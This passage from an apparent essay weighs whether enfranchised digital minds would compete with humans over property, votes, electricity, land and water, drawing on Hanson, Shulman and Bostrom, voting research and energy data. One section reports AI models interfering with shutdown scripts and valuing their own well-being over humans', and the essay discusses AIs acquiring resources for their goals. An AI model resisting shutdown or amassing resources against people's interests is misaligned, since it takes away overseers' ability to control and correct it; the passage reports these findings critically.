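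Another commenter pointed out that corporations can be ruthless too, yet laws keep them fairly useful. Byrnes was not reassured, because corporations also lobby for lower taxes and weaker pollution rules. AIs could do the same, and unlike the people who run corporations, they don't need to breathe the air.

Barnett answered that humans would become easier to harm, but that there would be less reason to harm them. He compared them to hunter-gatherers, whom modern people rarely see as an obstacle to their goals because hunter-gatherers control so little. The comparison is less comforting than he intends, since farmers and ranchers took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once lived on, often because they wanted it and not because its inhabitants were a threat. This history suggests that a weak group is safest when it doesn't occupy anything a stronger group wants.

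His better argument is that today's AIs might support rules protecting less capable beings because newer AIs will overtake them, just as humans protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. A digital citizen who expected to be obsolete in five years would have a selfish reason to vote to protect property from confiscation, including property owned by humans.

Barnett's forecast depends on secure property rights, which a digital majority in a mixed democracy could vote to change. A commenter who works on methods for controlling AI wrote that most of his worries about losing power to AIs would disappear if they never lied or broke the law, but honest, law-abiding AIs could still vote for such a change.

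### Humans as owners

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulated human minds, or "ems", do nearly all the work. They live in a few hot, crowded cities filled with computer hardware and cooling pipes, and their economy doubles roughly every month. Most ems work for half or more of their waking hours, but wages are so low that they can barely afford to exist. Humans live far from these cities, and most enjoy a comfortable retirement, largely on their investments in the em economy.

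With growth this fast, a small investment might be enough to live on. If $1,000 grew as fast as the economy, it would become about $4 million within a year. But a human with no savings would still have nothing, and could not live on an em's wages. Hanson's humans are therefore safe only if they own assets before their labour loses its value, or if someone with assets supports them.

Humans who own data centres would share some political interests with the ems running in them. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns data centres would want them to have reliable electricity and good security, and so would the ems. A human party that promised to cut off power to the data centres would threaten its own voters' pensions.

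However, an owner can profit from digital minds without caring how well they live, and low wages are generally good for shareholders. If humans owned most of the data centres and digital minds did most of the work, a proposal for a digital minimum wage would set human owners against digital workers. Ownership would then reinforce the divide between humans and digital minds, unless many digital minds were owners too. Hanson expects wealth to vary more among ems than among people today, even though their wages would vary less, so wealth might divide each group internally.

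He also suggests that ems would leave human property alone because the institutions that keep the peace among the strong can also protect the weak. A rich em who let others confiscate a human's shares might fear losing its own next. But governments have often taken one group's property and left everyone else's alone. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans they had made to people the Inquisition imprisoned, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The damage to trade didn't stop the confiscations, and Emmer thinks the king and the nobility could do little about them.

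In Hanson's scenario, ems and humans do not have equal votes. He expects em society to be less democratic than ours and thinks that one vote per em would fail because ems run at such different speeds. He suggests that weighting votes by speed might work, but a typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it would have about as much voting power as a thousand humans. Humans' pensions would then depend on laws they could hardly influence.

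### A bargain over nearly everything

Shulman and Bostrom consider how much humans would need to keep. They compare giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The table supposes that the economy has grown to a million times its present size. (That figure is only an illustration. Shulman and Bostrom say that wealth would be many orders of magnitude greater than today's.)

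| Who gets the resources | Human resources compared with today's total | Value to humans | Value by total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 1,000,000 times | 100% | Far below 100% |
| Digital minds get everything | None | 0% | 100% |
| Digital minds get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 100 times | Perhaps over 90% | About 99.99% |

The compromise does well by both standards because humans and digital minds benefit from extra resources in different ways. Total well-being rises more or less in proportion to what digital minds receive, so losing 0.01 per cent of the resources reduces the value by about 0.01 per cent. Humans get most of what they want from a small part of such enormous wealth. The 90 per cent figure depends on human wants levelling off. If every tenfold increase in resources were equally valuable to humans, reaching 100 times today's total would take two such increases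 and reaching a million times would take six. The compromise would then give humans only a third of the possible gain, though they would still be far better off than with nothing.

Both sides could accept this out of self-interest. If each had an even chance of taking everything, each could expect half of its best outcome on average. By agreeing to share, humans would get 90 per cent of theirs and digital minds 99.99 per cent. By this arithmetic, humans should refuse only if they are more than 90 per cent sure of winning, and digital minds only if they are more than 99.99 per cent sure.

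That bargain works while the outcome of a vote is in doubt. Once digital citizens greatly outnumbered humans, they might be certain of winning any vote, and would then lose their original reason for keeping the bargain. But they would gain almost nothing by breaking it. In the earlier basic-income example, each digital voter gave up nearly half of an equal share to keep humans alive, whereas here each gives up one part in ten thousand. Slight goodwill towards humans, or a small fear of the disorder that might follow, could be enough to preserve the bargain.

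Digital minds would give up more by keeping the bargain if they wanted a resource that humans needed and that did not grow with the economy, such as land. A 0.01 per cent share of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Montenegro. Humanity could not live in that space, so the bargain would have to give humans a much larger share of the land than of total wealth.

Shulman and Bostrom admit that describing a good outcome for both sides is easier than making it last once a large and highly capable digital population outnumbers the humans it protects. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who have good lives, want to preserve the arrangement and will design later generations to want the same. They compare the human share to the support societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled and the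 British royal family.

They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but genetically engineering a child to do so would be more controversial. Democracy adds a further objection, because whoever designed the majority would have largely decided how it voted before the campaign began. At every election, those digital citizens would give up a little of their own material interest because of values someone else chose for them.

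## The view that needs do not decide political positions

Human voters also vote against their material interests, though nobody designed them to. A landlord may vote for rent control, and a pensioner may vote for a party that wants to spend more on schools. On the third view this is normal, because several things have to happen before a need becomes a political position. Suppose a digital citizen who needs electricity has to vote on a new gas power station. Some party has to offer it that choice. The citizen then has to notice that the vote affects its supply, work out whether gas would be cheaper than the alternatives, and decide how much cheap power matters compared with the health of people who live near the station. Two digital citizens running on identical hardware could differ at any of those last three steps.

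### How well self-interest predicts human opinion

In the 1950s, political scientists thought self-interest strongly influenced Americans' views on welfare policy, but later surveys changed many of their minds. Sears, Lau, Tyler and Allen (1980) used a survey from the 1976 presidential election to compare people with and without a personal stake in policies on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, which meant sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to reduce racial segregation. A personal stake made very little difference to the policies people supported or how they voted, while ideology, party loyalty and racial prejudice, which these researchers call symbolic attitudes, made a large difference. David Sears and Carolyn Funk later reviewed many such studies and found that self-interest had weak effects on most policy attitudes.

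*Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) extends the comparison to opinions on health insurance and government-guaranteed jobs and incomes, using American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Symbolic attitudes still predicted these opinions much better than self-interest did. The economists Blinder and Krueger designed their own survey for *What Does the Public Know about Economic Policy* (2004), with questions on topics including taxes, Social Security and health insurance. Ideology mattered most to respondents' opinions and self-interest mattered least.

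Suppose half of all voters lack health insurance, and 55 per cent of them favour a national scheme, compared with 45 per cent of insured voters. Insurance and opinion then have a weak correlation of 0.1, and insurance accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). The ten-point gap could still decide an election, but it would not divide voters into two camps. If an electorate were half human and half digital, and 90 per cent of digital citizens but only 10 per cent of humans supported a policy, the correlation would be 0.8 and the kind of citizen would account for 64 per cent of the variation. Weak effects are therefore compatible with material interests mattering a good deal in politics, but hard to reconcile with those interests deciding nearly everybody's position.

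### When the stakes are clear

Self-interest affects people's views on some questions more than on others. To find out why, Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), in *When Self-Interest Matters*, ran an experiment inside a national telephone survey. They asked about three issues, including Social Security reform and the tax deduction for mortgage interest. They defined self-interest narrowly, as "the tangible, relatively immediate, personal or family benefits of a policy" (quoted in adambrown.info's study notes, *Chong, Citrin and Conley*). Before the policy questions, interviewers prompted some respondents to think about their own gains and losses and others to think about society as a whole. Respondents gave more self-interested answers if they had a clear stake or had been prompted to consider it. Those with less at stake relied more on their values. Campaigns can prompt voters in the same way,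 so a party that keeps talking about electricity bills might lead people to take political positions based on an interest they had not been considering.

The strongest evidence against this view comes from a case where chance decided who had a stake. In December 1969 the United States drew birthdays by lottery to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used interviews, from before and after the lottery, with men who had left high school in 1965. Compared with men who had safe numbers, men whose birthdays were drawn early turned more strongly against the war, became more liberal, and voted more for Democrats. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers. The draft number had a larger effect than teenage party loyalty, which reverses the usual result, and some of its effect remained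 in interviews in the 1990s.

Winning money has a much smaller effect. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) surveyed 342 winners of an American state lottery. Those who had won more were more hostile to taxes on inherited wealth. They may also have been a little more hostile to redistribution in general, but their broader views on inequality and social insurance hardly differed from those of smaller winners. An inheritance tax takes a visible sum from a rich person's family, whereas the effect of "redistribution" on any one household is harder to work out.

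A national survey can also miss a strong effect of self-interest if few people have the relevant stake. Malhotra, Margalit and Mo (2013) studied American technology workers, who compete with foreigners on H-1B visas (temporary permits for skilled workers), and found that self-interest did affect their views on those visas. A random national sample would contain too few such workers to show this.

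Having a stake also has little effect on how people vote if they can't connect it to government policy. Some research finds that self-interest influences politically sophisticated voters more, presumably because they are better at making that connection. If so, well-informed digital citizens might vote more selfishly than humans do.

### The dispute over what counts as self-interest

The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think that researchers made self-interest look like a weak influence on political views by defining it too narrowly. In ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest*, they give the example of someone who has a job and supports unemployment insurance. This person may expect to lose the job one day, but researchers usually count them as voting against their interests because they pay for a benefit they don't receive. Weeden and Kurzban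 also count benefits to friends and allies as self-interest, because people are often better off when their allies are. Under this wider definition, ordinary differences of opinion between demographic groups often reflect self-interest.

The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he asked Weeden and Kurzban to add standard control variables, such as whether respondents call themselves liberal or conservative. He said he would accept their case if the controls had only small effects and the effects of self-interest shrank by less than 25 per cent.

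Whether Caplan's test is fair depends on whether self-interest shapes ideology. Suppose uninsured people are 20 points more likely than insured people to support a national health scheme, but 12 of those points disappear when the researcher compares only people with the same ideology. The effect has shrunk by 60 per cent, so it fails the test. Caplan is right to discard the 12 points if liberals are simply more likely to choose jobs without insurance. But if going without insurance made people liberal, those points are part of the effect of self-interest, and controlling for ideology hides them. Researchers usually cannot tell from ordinary surveys which came first. They can with the draft lottery, because it used birthdays, which ideology could not influence, and in that case self-interest did change ideology.

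With digital minds, researchers could run the experiment directly. They could make two copies of one mind, give one a guaranteed electricity supply and the other an unreliable one, and see whether their politics drifted apart. (This would raise obvious ethical problems, since the second copy might suffer.)

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Kurzban said in *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine, that self-interest may not matter on questions far removed from everyday concerns. The studies that find weak effects also tend to make exceptions for large and obvious stakes. The evidence suggests self-interest matters most when a policy's effect on the voter is large, clear and fairly certain, and that many policies don't meet those conditions.

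A digital mind's need for electricity might give it a large and clear enough stake to influence its vote, since the mind stops running without power and a metered price is easy to understand. But the size of the stake would depend on the proposal. A plan to disconnect data centres during shortages would resemble a military draft. If the proposal were to raise electricity prices by 2 per cent, it would be more like an ordinary tax question, and a digital citizen's values could easily outweigh its interests. Secure backups would also lower the stakes of disconnection, because a mind that expects to resume has less to fear from an interruption than a conscript has from a war.

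A state has some influence over how sharply needs divide voters. If its constitution guaranteed everyone enough food or electricity to survive, whoever won the election, the remaining disputes would be about comfort and growth. Most of the evidence that needs have only weak effects on political positions comes from the United States, where an election rarely decides whether voters have enough to eat, so it is a poor guide to a state where survival depends on the result.

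### Why Chewas and Tumbukas are allies in one country

Even a clear difference between two groups may have no political effect if politicians have no use for it. The political scientist Daniel Posner found an unusually good test of this in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004). In 1891 the British South Africa Company drew the border between what are now Zambia and Malawi for administrative convenience, with little regard for who lived there. It divided two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, so that each now has members in both countries. Posner compared a Chewa village and a Tumbuka village in Zambia with a similar pair across the border in Malawi. The land and each people's culture are much the same on both sides. People in all four villages could readily describe how the two groups differed, for instance in their languages, dances and what a family pays when a son marries.

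People in the two countries disagreed about whether those differences mattered. In Malawi, about 60 per cent of the people Posner surveyed said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with about 20 per cent in Zambia. More than half in Malawi said they would not marry into the other group, compared with about a quarter in Zambia.

Chewas and Tumbukas are rivals in Malawi but allies in Zambia, which Posner attributes to the size of each group relative to the country's population. In Malawi, Chewas make up about 28 per cent of the population and Tumbukas about 12 per cent, so each group is large enough for a politician to build a national party around it. In Zambia the figures are roughly 7 and 4 per cent. A Zambian politician who appealed only to Chewas would have no chance of governing, so politicians there have appealed to both groups as Easterners,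 in competition with people from other regions.

The study compares only two countries, so any other difference between them might contribute to the result. For example, Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for three decades, promoted the Chewa language and culture at the expense of others, and it is hard to know how much resentment would exist if he had not. Posner could reply that Banda favoured the Chewas because they were numerous enough to be worth favouring. More importantly for the question of digital citizens, the differences that did not divide Chewas and Tumbukas politically in Zambia were cultural. The two groups eat the same kinds of food and farm similar land. Voters may find it easier to ignore a difference in marriage customs than a dispute over who gets the electricity.

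If the mechanism does carry over, its effect would depend on the digital share of the vote. With 3 per cent of votes, digital citizens could not win an election alone. But a party for humans would not help a politician much either, because nearly all of its opponents' supporters would also be human. Candidates would look for smaller groups, such as farmers or city dwellers, and some might add digital citizens to their coalition. If digital citizens had 90 per cent of votes, the position would be reversed, and politicians would compete mainly over divisions among digital minds. Politicians should be most tempted to campaign on the human–digital difference when the two groups are closer in size, because either could then supply most of a winning majority.

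A small group would still not be safe, because a politician who doesn't need the votes of 3 per cent of the electorate may lose nothing by blaming them for high electricity prices. The law would also partly control the group's size, by limiting copying or dividing one vote among copies. Lawmakers who set those rules would be deciding how useful the division between humans and digital minds was to their successors.

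### Voters whose preferences someone designed

Zambian politicians had to choose among existing differences, whereas the makers of digital minds could choose what those minds want as voters. A digital mind might then have a material need that does not lead it to want anything political.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a designer could create a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or only that someone presses a particular red button at least once. The first wish is already satisfied, and no election could change that. Such a mind would need electricity to run, but nothing it wanted would depend on its running, so it would have no selfish reason to vote for cheaper power. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this possibility doesn't depend on any theory of machine consciousness, because computers can have preferences if preferences are just whatever best explains a system's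 goal-directed behaviour.

Some philosophers would deny that satisfying such an odd wish makes a life go better. They would exclude, for example, a person's obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could give digital minds more familiar wishes instead. Humans want love, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and virtual reality could supply close equivalents with few resources. A digital citizen with these wishes would want some computing power, but perhaps no more than it already had.

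It also matters whether a mind's goals refer to itself. Bostrom and Shulman call a goal "non-indexical" if it does not refer to the mind that holds it. "I should keep running" is an indexical goal. If a million copies share it, each wants electricity for itself, and they become rivals when power is short. "Somebody should cure malaria" is non-indexical. A million copies with that goal want the same thing, and any of them would accept being switched off if another could use the power better. They would also vote as a bloc, united by their values rather than their needs. Those values might set them against humans, for instance if they wanted hospital money spent on laboratories.

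A mind without self-interest would still want resources. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to keep running and to acquire resources, because it can achieve little otherwise. The malaria researchers would want more data centres even if none of them cared about its own survival. To keep digital citizens' consumption modest, designers would have to give them goals that can be completed, or a strong wish to leave enough for others.

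Shulman and Bostrom propose a version of the second option, in which a digital majority wants to preserve human protections. They consider the objection that engineering consent in such detail is wrong in itself, particularly if the designer does so before the new mind exists. That mind would never have had the chance to argue with its maker about values, as a child can with her parents.

They offer two replies. The first is that a human embryo will develop some character without any intervention, so parents can leave it alone, but programmers have to train a digital mind for something and might as well choose something with good results. The second is that digital minds might avoid the inner conflict of a person engineered to please her parents, who might have other desires underneath, and sacrifice too much or feel terribly guilty when she let them down. Digital minds might avoid this if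 their makers could give them more unified motives, or if their preference for respecting humans were weak enough not to interfere with the rest of their lives.

The first reply shows that programmers have to choose, but it does not follow that they are entitled to choose in their own favour. Similarly, a trustee has to invest the money in something but is not allowed to lend it to himself. The second reply addresses the welfare of the designed mind, but it does not answer the democratic objection that the mind's designers would largely have settled the election in advance.

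Bostrom and Shulman do not think designing an AI's motives is generally wrong, but they place limits on it. If an AI can judge its own creation, they want it to be likely to approve, and they would avoid creating a miserable mind even if it approved. They doubt that consent is enough protection when someone engineered it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into a huge underclass. They also recommend creating minds whose combined preferences do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population, and they give this more weight the more powerful the new minds are. The vote would give digital minds considerable power, so this recommendation would carry some weight for them.

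A political party could pay for minds that are loyal to it, and a government could alter existing minds to favour whoever is in office. Bostrom and Shulman worry in particular that social pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction could cause polarisation to spiral as each side tries to match the other's commitment. One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state of a mind inspect later changes and approve or veto them. For example, a digital citizen whose politics changed just before an election could have its earlier self review the change.

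Designed preferences therefore weaken the link between needs and votes, but they don't make a division between humans and digital minds less likely. Designers could remove such a division by building digital citizens who are content, or someone could create one by building angry digital citizens for profit.

### The political opinions of language models

Today's language models are the closest thing to digital minds whose political opinions researchers can study, though nobody knows whether they have interests of their own. In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, mostly from websites that help German and Dutch voters choose a party. Its answers favoured taxing flights, restricting rent increases and legalising abortion, and came closest to the positions of the Green parties in both countries. That version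 of ChatGPT is now several generations old, so the result may not apply to current models.

Later studies complicate it. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave different answers when researchers stopped forcing them to pick a listed option, and that small changes in wording also affected the answers. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2025), in *Assessing political bias in large language models*, compared several openly available models with the positions of German parties in the 2024 European election. Larger models tended to agree with parties on the left, while smaller ones were more often neutral, especially in English. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The respondents saw most models as leaning left, but saw less slant after the researchers instructed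 the models to be neutral.

Developers now treat political slant as something to adjust before release. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and used one of its own models to judge whether each model helped both sides equally well. The even-handedness scores were 94 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality.

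Studies of models' stated preferences about their own continuation have drawn more startling headlines. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and inferred the values that best explained their choices. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But the method relies on forced choices, and Röttger and colleagues had found that these don't reliably indicate what a model says when it isn't forced to choose.

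Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue working on maths problems. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test with instructions making clear that shutdown took priority over the task, and the interference stopped. This looks more like confusion about which instruction mattered than a wish to survive.

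In 2025, Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it and reported that the model was generally neutral about its retirement. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, named its lack of memory and continuity as a concern in interviews before its release in 2026. Anthropic trains its models partly on a document about their character, in which it invites them to think about memory and continuity, and this may have influenced Opus 4.6's answer.

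Studies that ask the most relevant questions are hard to find, such as whether a model would give scarce electricity to a data centre or a hospital, or whether it wants more computing power for itself. Researchers could easily ask a model these questions, but they would struggle to interpret the answers. A language model learns from text written by humans, who need clean air and almost never worry about servers. Developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. If it recommends a tax on flights, it may be repeating what educated humans tend to write about flights. The tax would cost it nothing, since it pays no bills, and its running does not depend on the vote. A single line of instructions can also make it argue for the opposite policy, while people with a stake in the outcome don't normally change their position so easily.

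The answers do support one part of the third view, that a digital system's stated position can differ from what its material needs would suggest. These systems run on large amounts of electricity, yet their answers on energy and the environment seem to depend much more on their training than on their need for power. The answers are much weaker evidence about a digital citizen who had kept memories for years, paid for its own power and expected to lose both if a particular party won. Such a citizen would resemble the men in the draft lottery more than it would resemble a language model answering a questionnaire.

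## How far humans and digital minds would compete for energy, land and water

Digital citizens would have a large stake in energy policy only if electricity were scarce and humans wanted it too. How scarce it became would depend partly on how much power each digital mind needs, which is harder to measure than human use. Nobody knows how much computation a mind takes, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

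### One individual of each kind

A person who eats 2,300 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of 111 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Most people use far more energy than they eat. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. That is about 400 watts for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Fuel for transport, heating and industry brings the total to roughly 2,400 watts for the average person and 9,000 for the average American.

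The best starting point for estimating the energy use of digital minds is the chip. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists recent Nvidia AI chips that draw between 700 and 1,000 watts. A data centre also needs power for cooling and for the rest of the server. The three cases in the table are assumptions, and all use a 1,000-watt chip.

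| Case | Minds and chips | Extra power for cooling and the rest of the server | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 minds share a chip | 20% | 1.2 watts |
| Middle | One mind per chip | 50% | 1,500 watts |
| High | One mind needs eight chips | 100% | 16,000 watts |

Shiller's benchmarks partly support the first two cases. The 1,000-watt chip can do up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second at a common level of precision. Running a thousand copies of a small language model, each processing 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would take about a third of that. Matching one human brain would take a little over a fifth, by the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Shiller adopts. The high case allows for a mind that is too big for one chip and can't share its hardware.

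The middle-case mind uses over 13 times as much power as a human gets from food, but less than the average person uses in total. (A human brain uses about 20 watts.) The comparison with total use slightly understates the digital mind's relative demand, because the human total includes raw fuel while the mind's figure counts only electricity, and a gas power station burns about two units of energy to deliver one of electricity.

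A mind that runs only part of the time uses less energy. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, which would lower the middle case to an average of 54 watts. But a digital citizen with a life of its own would probably want to run all day.

### Ten digital minds for a year

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If so, they say, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds in a shortage. Each digital mind would have to run on 1/120 of the power a human needs (10 minds × 12 months).

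If the human figure counts only food, each digital mind gets 0.93 watts, less than even the low case needs. If it counts total energy use, each gets 20 watts at the world average or 75 at the American average. At 20 watts each, about 75 minds would have to share the chip that serves one mind in the middle case. The supposition is therefore plausible for small minds but wrong, at least on present hardware, for any mind that needs as much computation as Carlsmith estimates a brain does.

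The right figure for human energy use depends on the kind of shortage. If a state has to decide who survives a blackout, it should exclude uses such as holiday flights. The relevant figure is then closer to the energy in a person's food, though still a few times higher, because farming, transport and cooking take more energy than the food contains. In an ordinary year, human voters would defend the whole 2,400 watts.

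Better chips could make the supposition true. Shiller estimates that their energy efficiency improves by around 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a middle-case mind would need 20 watts after about 13 years and 0.93 watts after about 22. But digital minds could use the saved energy to run faster, which Shulman and Bostrom expect them to value highly. Something similar is already happening with AI. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy used per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, yet total consumption keeps rising because people use AI more and give it harder tasks.

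### Fields, solar panels and cooling water

The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A large solar farm in a sunny place produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so 2,000 square metres would yield 20,000 watts. That is enough for 13 middle-case minds. Used as cropland, the same area feeds one person, who takes in 111 watts. Plants store very little of the sunlight that reaches them, and farmers feed much of the harvest to animals. (Someone who lived on wheat alone would need only about 700 square metres.)

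Water is harder to compare because data centres cool their chips in different ways, and some evaporate almost none. The next table assumes cooling evaporates one litre per kilowatt-hour and leaves out water used in power stations and chip factories.

| | Land | Water per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2,000 m² of cropland | About 3,500 litres to grow food, mostly rain |
| Low-case digital mind | 0.12 m² of solar farm | 0.03 litres |
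| Middle-case digital mind | 150 m² of solar farm | 36 litres |
| High-case digital mind | 1,600 m² of solar farm | 380 litres |

In all three cases, a digital mind needs less land and water than a human. Its solar panels also don't need good soil and can stand in a desert. If there were as many middle-case minds as humans and they ran entirely on solar power, their panels would cover about 1.2 million square kilometres, which is about the size of South Africa, or 8 per cent of the area now under crops. A population that size would not make land a fixed factor in Korinek's sense, but if it doubled four times, its panels would cover more land than is now under crops.

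Competition could start much earlier in particular places. A data centre needs a grid connection, which is often easier to get beside farms and towns than in a desert. Water can also be scarce in one valley and plentiful in the next. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a measure in Kansas that bans, for ten years, data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, about what 1,200 Americans use at home. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, a data centre would reach that limit at about 16 megawatts, enough to run about 10,500 middle-case minds. Each mind would use about a ninth as much water as an American uses at home, but residents might well object to 10,500 of them drawing on the same aquifer.

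### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of world demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their consumption grew by 17 per cent that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. The IEA first projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises this to 1,000, with AI-optimised sites responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

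If every data centre ran only digital minds in 2030, 1,000 terawatt-hours would support about 7 million of them in the high case, 76 million in the middle case and 95 billion in the low case. The first figure is roughly the population of Bulgaria, and the last is more than eleven times the number of humans alive. A forecast of total electricity use is therefore almost no help in estimating how many digital voters there could be.

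World totals also don't show how concentrated the demand is. The IEA says a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction would use as much as 2 million. A single site can therefore use as much as a city, and its neighbours may worry about their electricity bills.

Whether those bills rise depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and a million households share the cost, paying $1,000 each. A data centre then connects and uses a fifth of the electricity, and everyone pays in proportion to use. If the grid has spare capacity, the data centre pays a fifth of the existing cost and each household's share falls to $800. If the grid needs new lines and power stations costing another $500 million a year, each household pays $1,200.

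Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reported in 2025 that American states where electricity demand grew faster had tended to see smaller price rises in the preceding years. But Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs by 2040.

Lawmakers could make data centres pay the extra cost. New Mexico's legislators are drafting such a rule, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). At present, the rule would protect households from paying companies' costs. If digital citizens lived in the data centres, it would charge one kind of household more than another for the same kilowatt-hour, and a dispute about tariffs would set humans against digital minds.

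### Whether hardware would limit the number of minds

Shiller argues that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, because chipmakers have met demand for half a century and will probably continue to. He estimates the future number of digital minds in two ways, counting AI systems with enough person-like traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they have interests of their own.

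The first adds up the ways people might use digital minds, including as companions, assistants, game characters and researchers. Shiller's median figures are about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. These figures are extremely uncertain, and the upper estimate for 2050 is 91 billion.

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second by 2050. With 0.01 per cent of that capacity, about 2.3 billion digital minds could run at once if each needed no more computing power than a small language model, but only about 3 million could if each needed as much as a human brain. Running 1.3 billion of these more demanding minds at once would take about 4 per cent of the total capacity. Shiller allows for digital minds getting up to 10 per cent, but thinks 0.1 per cent or less is most plausible.

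Electricity might be more of a problem than chips. Shiller calculates that 1 per cent of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ operations a second on current chips. His moderate scenario for 2050 requires about 300 times as many. Efficiency gains of 40 per cent a year would close the gap in about 17 years, so 1 per cent would be enough for this scenario if the trend lasts that long. He notes that this electricity would cost less than $100 billion a year, which a profitable industry could afford.

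Shiller's conclusion that compute will be sufficient also assumes that people build digital minds to meet human needs, and a person can only use so many companions and secretaries. Digital citizens might create new minds for reasons of their own. The closest category in his report is "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role. He expects people to build few of them, since they have no obvious use and might be dangerous. But he adds that without regulation some might reproduce, possibly in very large numbers, and that his model leaves this out. His argument is therefore weakest for the minds most likely to become citizens.

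### How fast supply could grow

Electricity supply is growing quickly, but grid connections are lagging behind. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next decade, compared with 5,000 over the last one. According to Infobae, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power stations, storage and large users are waiting for a grid connection, and annual spending on grids would have to rise by about half to meet demand in 2030.

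Data centres face the same delays. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, developers plan far more of them than the grid can serve. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the *World Energy Outlook*, reports that some operators intend to burn gas on site. By August 2026 they had planned about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in the United States alone, but gas turbines are arriving late.

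Data centres and power supplies would limit how fast a digital population could grow. If data-centre electricity use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would double in about four and a half years. The human population's most recent doubling took nearly fifty years.

Building more power stations might not make electricity cheap for long. Suppose a middle-case mind earns $3 an hour after paying for its chip and uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity in that hour. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 30 cents and the mind keeps $2.70. If copying continues as long as it is profitable and power stations can't keep up, these minds could bid the price as high as $2 per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses a steady kilowatt, as in the IEA's comparison, would then pay about $17,500 a year instead of $1,750. Competition among the minds would probably push their earnings down before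 the price got that high. More supply would help humans only if it grew faster than the number of minds that could pay for it.

Digital minds can wait when electricity is scarce. During a heatwave, a data centre could slow its digital residents down for an afternoon to leave more power for air conditioning and hospitals. Portfolio reports that some places already give priority to data centres that can reduce their demand or bring their own supply. Digital citizens might accept this in return for cheaper electricity. They would be less willing if the grid operator always interrupted them first, or if they could lose their jobs by slowing down.

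### Horses and herders

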